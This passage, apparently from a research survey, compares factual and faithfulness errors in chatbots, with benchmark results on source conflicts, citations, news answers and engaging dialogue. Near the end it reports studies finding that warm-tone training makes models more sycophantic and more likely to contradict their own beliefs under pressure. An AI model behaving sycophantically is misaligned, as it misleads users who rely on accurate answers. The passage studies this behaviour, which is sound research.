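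*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models follow a source even when it is wrong. For each of about 1,000 school science questions, a language model wrote a long passage of invented evidence for a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models then had to choose an answer using only the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People chose the passage's answer 95% of the time on a sample of the questions.

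*ClashEval* counts it as a mistake when a model gives up its own correct answer for a wrong one in its source. Wu and colleagues used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a page containing the answer, and altered the answer on the page. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the page was wrong, it adopted the page's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the page was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models adopted the page's answer about 90% of the time.

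By these two tests, GPT-4o rejected its source too often on school science and followed it too often on *ClashEval* in the same year. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. GPT-4o could already answer the school science questions almost perfectly, and the false claims were absurd. Many of the *ClashEval* questions concern obscure figures, where a small change is plausible.

Newer models follow a bare false statement almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. In a second condition, the model answered the question before seeing the sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often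 each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5.5 got just 62% of the questions right without any document, so accepting the false answer was often reasonable. But on the questions it got right, it still switched to the false answer 98% of the time when the prompt reminded it of its own answer and then gave the false sentence. A model may also treat an unqualified statement followed by a question as a premise that the user wants it to accept. The scoring only matched names in the reply, so it could have missed replies that repeated the false name to dispute it.

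Telling GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge worked much less well in a study with full passages. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. The plausible passages came from questions on which real sources disagree, so the low score shows that the model often failed to follow the instruction, not that its answers were false.

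Sun and colleagues also measured how well models point out a conflict. They supplied two contradictory passages and expected the model to present both answers. When both passages were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 60.2. Models do better when they are told what to look for. In another *FaithEval* task, OpenAI's GPT-4 models were instructed to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed, and they averaged 89%.

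### What changes the outcome

Models are more likely to reject implausible claims. In *ClashEval*, the further a page's figure lay from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it, which fits the olanzapine example. Models are therefore most likely to repeat small misprints. Plausibility mattered less when Sun and colleagues told models to use only the passage. The models did worse when the passage contradicted their own answer than when it agreed, but they showed no strong preference for plausible contradictions over absurd ones.

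The model's prior confidence also matters. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted the page's answer more often when they were less confident in their original answer, as estimated from the probability they gave it. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how well a model knows a fact. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% of the time for well-known ones.

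Both effects are sensible, since an absurd claim is less likely to be true and a well-known fact is less likely to be misremembered. Other influences have nothing to do with which side is right. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on texts that contradicted themselves and found that they consistently favored whichever evidence came first. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the same passage made models rely on it more, although repetition adds no evidence. In the game worlds that Liu and colleagues built, models relied on notices even when the notices contradicted what the models had observed directly.

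Warnings don't always help either. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which a separate model marked medical evidence as implausible or dangerous before two small models read it. The small models became slightly less certain but still tended to accept the evidence.

### What this does to test scores

Suppose a leaflet gives a maximum dose of 300 mg, but the true maximum is 30 mg. A faithfulness test counts only 300 mg as correct and a factual test counts only 30 mg, so training a chatbot to do better on one test can lower its score on the other. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) reports that popular methods for improving factual accuracy substantially reduced models' ability to adopt new facts from a supplied text.

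A reply that gives both figures contains no error under the definitions used here, but it can fail both the factuality test and the faithfulness test. A program that splits the reply into atomic claims may drop the words "the leaflet gives" and mark 300 mg as false. A faithfulness test that requires support for every claim, as Google's document test does, will reject 30 mg because that figure isn't in the leaflet.

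Models used as judges also face the conflict between source and memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in several answer keys with false ones and told judges to grade by the key. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected replies that matched the false key. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With a weaker judge, a test meant to reward following the source may instead reward replies that match the judge's memory.

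Developers can test reading without interference from a model's memory. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses texts about imaginary facts, so the model has no memory to fall back on. If a model reads those texts well but misreports a false text about a familiar subject, its problem is handling the conflict between the text and its memory, rather than reading. Developers can also leave out the disputed task. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting models for uses that include law, takes from *FaithEval* the tasks that reward answering "unknown" or pointing out contradictory documents, but not the one that rewards repeating false science.

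### Scoring the flags

Scoring models on whether they flag conflicts would remove the worst contradiction, because a model could score well by reporting the leaflet accurately and warning about the dose. With the method in *Don't Pick a Winner*, which labels remembered statements as memory, a Qwen model stated the conflict in 76.9% of the cases where the context contained a wrong fact. But a score that counted only these successes would reward a model for flagging everything.

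False alarms matter because most documents are probably right about most things. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents contain a relevant error, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will raise 16 justified warnings and 49 false ones. Asking a model to look for conflicts can also make its ordinary answers worse. When Ming and colleagues added their instruction about conflicts to questions on normal texts, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

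The score would also have to account for the rest of the reply. GPT-5's splinter advice would pass a test that checked only for a warning, so Sambara and colleagues were right to count separately how often a model corrected an assumption and how often it went along with it.

Not all conflicts between sources need the same kind of flag. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses categories that separate misinformation from outdated information and from answers that are all correct because the question was too vague. A chatbot should warn users about misinformation, give the date of outdated information, and explain why a vague question has several correct answers.

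Even a good flagging score can't determine when a user wants a flag, so the test's designers have to decide that for each request. They could divide the questions into two groups. For questions about a text, such as the novel, the rulebook or a plain summary, they would grade faithfulness and penalize unnecessary corrections. For questions a user will act on, such as the dose, they would require an accurate report of the source, a warning if it is wrong and no advice that depends on the error. Averaging the two groups' scores would again hide which group a model handles badly.

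## Which kind of error occurs more often

Researchers disagree about whether factual errors or faithfulness errors matter more. Each side argues that the error it considers more important occurs more often, that users catch it less often, and that it does more harm when they miss it, but the two sides give different reasons for these claims.

| Premise | Factual errors first | Faithfulness errors first |
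|---|---|---|
| Frequency | People mostly ask open-domain chatbots open questions about the world | Chatbots now search the web and read files, so more replies have a source to misreport |
| Detection | People ask because they don't know the answer, and they have no text to compare it with | A citation makes a claim look checked, and few readers open it |
| Harm | People act on what they believe about the world, wherever the claim came from | People who upload a contract or a medical letter rely on the reply instead of reading the text |

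The three premises work together. Suppose a chatbot makes n errors of one kind per 1,000 replies, users catch a share c of them, and each error they miss does harm h on average. Then

harm per 1,000 replies = n × (1 − c) × h.

The less frequent kind of error can still matter more if each one does more harm. For example, if users catch half the errors of each kind, 20 errors that each do three units of harm do more total harm than 50 that each do one.

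### Reasons without counts

The claim that factual errors are more common is based on Huang and colleagues' view that open-ended chatbots mostly hallucinate about facts. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues, who also focused on factual errors, counted how often each kind occurs.

Zhang and colleagues base their choice on the lack of an agreed authority, which supports the detection premise, and on the side effects in practical use, which support the harm premise. Neither reason concerns how often errors occur. They also observe that most recent research deals with factual errors, but this doesn't show that chatbots make those errors more often.

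Those who think faithfulness errors are more common reply that chatbots have changed. The full report of the EBU study of news answers quotes NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which reported that as chatbots adopted live web search, the share of its news questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. This shows only that faithfulness errors have more opportunities to occur, and how many more depends on what people ask for.

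### How many requests come with a source

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of chatbot use. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The study used GPT-5-mini to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, and no person read the messages.

Two of their topics are likely to involve a source. About two-thirds of the Writing messages asked ChatGPT to work on a text the user supplied, for example by editing, translating or summarizing it. Seeking Information covers requests for facts about people, products and current events, which Chatterji and colleagues describe as a close substitute for web search. If ChatGPT searched before answering every one of these, the shares of messages with a source would be:

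| | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Writing that works on the user's text (two-thirds) | 24% | 16% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Total with a source, if every information request triggers a search | 38% | 40% |

The total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although the table assumes that the two-thirds figure held in both years. The source was mostly the user's own text in 2024, but by 2025 it was more often a web page. Users can compare a reply with text they supplied, but when they ask a question they may never see the page the answer draws on.

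The estimate of 40% could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if ChatGPT answered many information requests without searching, which is uncertain because Chatterji and colleagues classified messages by topic, not by whether ChatGPT searched. The estimate is too low if ChatGPT also searched before giving advice. Practical Guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up another 29% of messages, and if ChatGPT searched before answering half of those, the total would rise to about 55%. The study also left out ChatGPT's business and education plans, whose users probably upload more documents. Even on the consumer plans, Writing made up 40% of work-related messages, so perhaps 27% of work-related messages came with a text.

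Other chatbots have a different mix of users. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while a study cited by Chatterji and colleagues found that it accounted for 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Programmers often paste in their own code, which a reply can also misdescribe. The estimate does not count the earlier conversation as a source, because every reply after the first has one.

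### Error rates in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has measured factual errors on real ChatGPT traffic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares both models with older ones, with web search enabled.

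| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with at least one major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3, an older reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o, an older fast model | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The fast model answers most questions, so its figures matter more for most users. It made a major factual error in about one in nine replies.

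The first two columns differ less than one might expect. The reasoning model made about 7.5 claims per reply. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of replies would contain an error, but only 4.8% contained a major one. Most of the errors were either minor or concentrated in a few replies.

Later figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of that model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its replies contained a major error. In the same results, GPT-5's reasoning model got 1.1% of its claims wrong, a quarter of the rate in the earlier chart, but made a major error in 7.3% of its replies, which is more than before. Since one rate fell and the other rose for the same model, the prompts or the grading must have changed. Models can therefore be compared only within each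 set of results, and in the later set GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5 on both measures.

OpenAI reports results for its newer models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also measures whether the new model repeats the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5, though it made only slightly fewer errors overall. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially error-prone and do not represent all traffic.

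All of these figures count false claims, so they measure only factual errors, not faithfulness errors. A reply that attributes a true claim to a page that doesn't contain it would not be counted as an error. The figures also don't show how much searching helped, because the chart covers only models that could browse.

### HalluHard: citations checked with and without search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots support what they write when they must cite a source for every factual claim. The test had 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be 1,000 miles away. Another language model played the user and asked a natural follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation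 had three replies.

A program then divided the replies on law, research and medicine into atomic claims, each with its citation, and looked up the cited work. It could read full texts, including PDF files, whereas older checkers such as SAFE saw only the snippets that a search engine displays. For each claim it decided two things:

- whether the cited work exists and matches the details given
- whether that work supports the claim

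A claim that failed on either point counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model described OpenAI's SimpleQA test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was real, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for packages and functions that don't exist and for installation commands that could not work. A reply with even one of these errors failed. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues checked up to five claims per reply in 100 conversations from each of the other fields.

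The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
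| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Even the best of the 17 configurations, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, failed about 30% of the time. This average combines shares of claims in three fields with shares of whole replies in programming, but Claude's figure is nearly the same without programming. Search helped greatly on research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 on law or Claude on programming, where failure rates rose slightly.

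For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims that cited a real work which did not support them:

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Real reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
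| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but it left GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims almost unchanged and halved Claude's. As a result, citations of real works that did not support the claim rose from 63% to 88% of GPT-5.2's failures and from 54% to 76% of Claude's.

This is the best evidence that search changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Search replaced many bad citations from memory, which count here as factual errors, with a smaller number of unsupported claims about fetched texts, which count as faithfulness errors.

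Fan and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims persist because a model can find the right paper without being able to read it. Paper titles appear all over the web, but detailed findings often appear only in the full text, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from a search result. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. This probably explains part of Claude's advantage, since an encyclopedia page is easier to open and report correctly.

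The error rate rose as conversations went on in every field except programming, where it fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the bad references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. A chatbot that repeats its own invented reference is consistent with the earlier conversation, so a test of faithfulness to the conversation would miss the error.

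More reasoning reduced errors only to a limited extent. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but Claude's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer replies with more references, which created more chances for error.

The judge checked whether a source supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. Claims that failed may still have been true, so a 30% failure rate doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. The judge was also imperfect. On just over 120 claims from ten replies, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

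### News answers: sourcing against accuracy

The EBU study is the largest in which people rated both kinds of problem in the same replies. In May and June 2025, journalists at the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. On each criterion, they rated a reply as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

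At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. At first sight, faithfulness errors (sourcing) appear about one and a half times as common as factual errors (accuracy).

That lead comes entirely from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its replies, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate of sourcing issues is about 18%, while the rate of accuracy issues stays at about 20% because it varied only from 18% to 22% between assistants.

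Many of Gemini's sourcing issues were also not faithfulness errors. The sourcing criterion covered replies with no sources at all, and 42% of Gemini's replies had no link to a specific page. Leaving out a link makes a reply harder to check but doesn't misreport anything. But in 54% of its replies, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini introduced its answer with "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

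The questions may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU report suggests that Gemini may have claimed to use that material without doing so. Few people ask questions that way, so the sourcing figures may be higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The accuracy figure includes some faithfulness errors, because journalists recorded altered and invented quotations as accuracy problems. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that did not appear in the articles it cited or anywhere else. Such a quotation is false and also misreports the source. Of the 1,053 replies with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Adding all of these cases to the sourcing figure for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity would raise it from 18% to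 about 21% at most, so the two kinds of error were about equally common for these three assistants.

Often a single claim contained both kinds of error. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited explained that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking, so the claim was false because it misstated the contents of an accurate page. Other replies contained only one kind of error. Perplexity made a factual error when it told a Czech broadcaster that the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia, where the law does not regulate it. Its reply to a German broadcaster contained a faithfulness error: it claimed that the broadcaster's news program had called Viktor Orbán's rule "authoritarian and illiberal", but those words were not on the cited page.

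The BBC's own replies in the international study, which was the second round, can be roughly compared with those from its first round in December 2024. The share of replies with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy issues from 31% to 25%. Gemini's rate of sourcing issues stayed at about 47%, while the rates for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%. The comparison is rough because the samples were small (362 and 237 replies) and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

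The accuracy results are close to OpenAI's figures. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI found a major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies to ordinary users. The prompts and graders differed, so the match may be partly luck. If it does hold, the newer models' lower rates on OpenAI's traffic suggest that factual errors in news answers have become less common since then, but there are no comparable figures over time for sourcing.

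### Full Fact and other tests from 2026

For a more recent report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

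The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive subjects. The recurring faults were mostly factual. Chatbots presented old figures and policies as current and described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

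Outdated answers are hard to classify from the answer alone. As in the example of the pope, the chatbot may have relied on its memory or on an old page, or it may have misreported a current one. Only the last is also a faithfulness error, but a grader who only compares the answer with the truth will record all three as factual errors. Tests designed like this one therefore tend to find more factual errors than faithfulness errors.

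Two tests of how chatbots handle false stories, published within days of each other in August 2026, had different results. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published corrections. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used questions written by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. Huo reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI-written summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

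Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different stories tested. A chatbot may find several published rebuttals of propaganda from a state campaign, but it will find none of a fake picture from this morning. Still, Full Fact's result after publication shows that a correct page on the web does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Why a hard test does not give a daily rate

HalluHard's 30% and OpenAI's 4.8% are both error rates for strong models with web access. They differ mainly because the tests require different things of the models.

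Fan and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for models. Half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and the medical questions resemble written examination papers. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure, apparently because they had some information about them. Far more people ask about well-documented subjects than obscure ones, and errors about well-documented subjects are rarer. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers public tests on well-documented topics, the best models got about 1% of their claims wrong.

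The EBU results show the same effect within one study. 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters could have reported almost any rate between the two by choosing different questions.

A hard test can also distort the balance between the two kinds of error. HalluHard's prompt required a citation for every factual claim, and in law it required the exact page or clause. This created more chances for faithfulness errors than in an ordinary reply, which has two or three links or none. The judge also failed a claim if the source supported only part of it. SimpleQA and similar tests have the opposite bias, because they detect only factual errors.

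Many everyday messages to chatbots ask for a poem, a friendlier email or a picture, and the replies may contain no factual claims. The same chatbot therefore has a lower error rate per message than per factual answer.

HalluHard's rates also come from models released in late 2025, and OpenAI alone has released at least two generations since. The comparison of models with and without search will probably stay useful longer than the rates, because it used the same models and questions in both conditions.

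### An estimate for all replies

The evidence on use and the evidence on errors can be combined. Let q be the share of replies that have a source. Among those replies, let f be the share with a faithfulness error and a the share with a factual error. Let b be the share of the remaining replies with a factual error. Across all replies, faithfulness errors are more common only if

q × f > q × a + (1 − q) × b,

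which is the same as

f − a > b × (1 − q) / q.

If 40% of replies have a source (q), as estimated for ChatGPT, faithfulness errors are more common overall only if f exceeds a by more than 1.5b. Suppose b, the share of replies without a source that contain a significant factual error, is only 2%. That is low compared with OpenAI's figures, but it allows for the many replies that are poems or emails. The faithfulness error rate among replies with a source (f) must then exceed their factual error rate (a) by more than three percentage points. In the EBU study of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, the faithfulness error rate ranged from two points below the factual error rate to one point above it, depending on how one counts quotations. On these numbers, factual errors were more common overall.

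Gemini's results would reverse that conclusion if every sourcing issue counted as a faithfulness error. Counted that way across all four assistants, faithfulness errors lead by 11 points, which is enough to reverse the conclusion unless more than about 7% of replies without a source are wrong. But much of that lead consists of missing links.

The result also depends heavily on how often a chatbot searches. For an assistant that searches or reads a file before 90% of its replies, the required lead falls from three points to about a quarter of a point. That difference is too small to detect from ratings of a few thousand news answers. Huang and colleagues' premise therefore probably holds for general use of ChatGPT in 2025, but is doubtful for a search assistant such as Perplexity.

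Even with extensive searching, faithfulness errors can outnumber factual errors only if many replies misreport their sources without saying anything false, because a claim that is both false and unsupported counts as one error of each kind. Typically, such a reply makes a true statement but cites a source that doesn't support it. Bao and colleagues' annotators could not agree on whether this was a fault.

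## Whether casual conversation deserves more tolerance for error

An error rate usually counts a slip in a chat about tennis the same as a slip in a medical answer. Ji and colleagues argued in 2022 that people can tolerate very little hallucination in summaries but somewhat more in dialogue, especially open-domain dialogue. Their argument has three steps:

1. Open-domain dialogue aims to engage the user as well as to be faithful.
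2. An engaging reply adds something that its source lacks.
3. Some hallucination is therefore acceptable in casual chat, as long as it involves no "severe factual issues".

They leave the second step implicit, writing only that a chatbot should engage the user without repeating what came before. In casual chat, the conversation is often the only source. If a user writes "I went to a concert last night", any reply except an echo or a question adds something, which is an extrinsic hallucination by Ji and colleagues' definition. Under the definitions used here, most of these additions are not errors, because the chatbot does not present them as coming from the source.

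The argument is much weaker as a defense of contradictions and false claims. Forgetting which concert the user went to doesn't make a chatbot more engaging. An invented fact about the band may be fun to read, but a true one may be just as fun. The argument excuses falsehoods only with the further premise that chatbots can't be as engaging without them.

### What people write when they chat

Human conversation does support the second step. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three collections of human-written dialogues used to train chatbots. The people who wrote the dialogues had been given texts to talk about, such as sentences from Wikipedia. Two linguists compared 200 replies from each collection with those texts.

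| Collection | Replies with unsupported content | Share of the unsupported content that was personal |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 50.9% |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 66.5% | 56.2% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 61.5% |

"Personal" here means opinions, feelings and experiences. The audit counted these as hallucinations even when they were true, such as when a speaker mentioned her own dog. Leaving them out would reduce the figure for Wizard of Wikipedia to roughly 30%, and some of the remaining additions were true.

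Models trained on these dialogues learned to produce unsupported content too. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did so in 81.2% of its replies after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. A model called CTRL, trained to avoid personal pronouns and stay close to the text, did so in only 36.0%. Another 42.0% of CTRL's replies were supported but uncooperative, mostly because they copied the text without responding to the other speaker.

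CTRL was more faithful than GPT-2, and more of its replies were both supported and cooperative (19.5%, compared with 11.7%). Its additional unhelpful replies had mainly replaced unsupported ones.

### Rewriting the dialogues

In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) tried to make replies faithful without making them dull. They paid crowd workers to edit the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, in which one speaker wants to learn about a subject and the other, the "wizard", has a text about it. The workers removed whatever the text did not support and paraphrased the text instead of copying it. If the text didn't answer the question, the wizard had to admit this and offer something interesting from the text. The wizard could not give bare replies such as "That's nice".

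In one dialogue, a speaker who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original version, the wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf". In the edited version, it says that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and describes how surfers ride a wave toward the shore.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. Raters judged 94.4% of a sample of the edited replies faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals. The team then trained two versions of the same model, T5, one on the edited dialogues and one on an older collection, and had people rate 200 replies from each. The raters scored engagingness from 1 to 4, based on how well a reply prompted an answer and moved the conversation forward.

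| Test conversations | Unfaithful replies: older data | Unfaithful replies: FaithDial | Engagingness: older data | Engagingness: FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% | 1.57 | 2.14 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Training on FaithDial made replies more faithful in all three tests and more engaging in two. But the raters scored engagingness only for replies they had judged faithful, so an unfaithful reply like "I absolutely love to surf" got no score. The ratings therefore show that faithful replies can be made more engaging, but not whether they are as engaging as unfaithful ones. The editing instructions also asked for engaging replies, which alone could explain the gain in engagingness.

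An earlier experiment avoids the first problem. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), crowd workers held nearly 100 conversations with each of two chatbots, one with live web search and one without, and rated every turn. They found the one with search more knowledgeable and more engaging. Search may have made it more engaging simply by giving it more to talk about, but the experiment shows that knowledge and engagement can improve together.

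### Experiments with newer models

In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) looked for the trade-off by comparing two ways of picking each token in FaithDial conversations. The software either always takes the most likely token or chooses at random among several likely ones, which makes the wording more varied. They used a model to classify replies as faithful or unfaithful, and a separate score to measure variety of wording.

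| Model | Faithful: most likely token | Faithful: random choice | Variety: most likely token | Variety: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9% | 75.3% | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5% | 85.4% | 37.7 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 91.5% | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.9% | 91.6% | 37.8 | 38.5 |

When responses were more varied, Llama 2 lost almost 12 points of faithfulness, while the largest model lost almost none. Results on a separate entailment measure were similar, except that Llama 3.1 lost 3.7 points. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the trade-off may be even smaller in current assistants, but this table does not show whether it is.

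Yang and colleagues then reduced the trade-off further by running the model twice for each token, once with the source and once without:

combined score = α × score with the source + (1 − α) × score without it.

The weight α rises when the two runs disagree, so the source has more influence over facts and the model's own habits have more influence over phrasing. Five people compared replies from Llama 2. For naturalness, they preferred the new method's replies 1.5 times as often as replies built from the most likely tokens, and they also judged the new method's replies more faithful. However, natural phrasing is only part of engagement, and the annotators read replies rather than having a conversation.

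Developers can also make a chatbot engaging by making it warm, but there is evidence that this increases factual errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations after rewriting the replies in a warmer tone. On tests of general facts, medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods, the warm versions were 7.4 percentage points more likely to be wrong. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold tone. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so they attributed the added errors to warmth.

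Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They retrained three small models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and accuracy still fell. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 74% to 65% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, whether the training replies were made warm or left unchanged. Small models may lose skills when retrained on any unsuitable text, which could explain why the cold-tone control, run on larger models, gave a different result.

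When Shi and colleagues switched to training examples that resembled the test tasks, the warm Llama kept its TruthfulQA score. But its score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, fell from 50% to 27%, and the other two models' MASK scores also fell. Matching the tone to the task, with warmth for emotional support and directness for mathematics, gave better MASK scores than constant warmth in all three models, and Llama's fell only to 42%. So warmth isn't the whole cause, but these results don't rule it out as a contributing cause.

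The argument for tolerating falsehoods depends on people enjoying a conversation more because of its false claims, which none of these experiments tested. What users of current assistants prefer is a separate question.

### Sorting sentences before checking them

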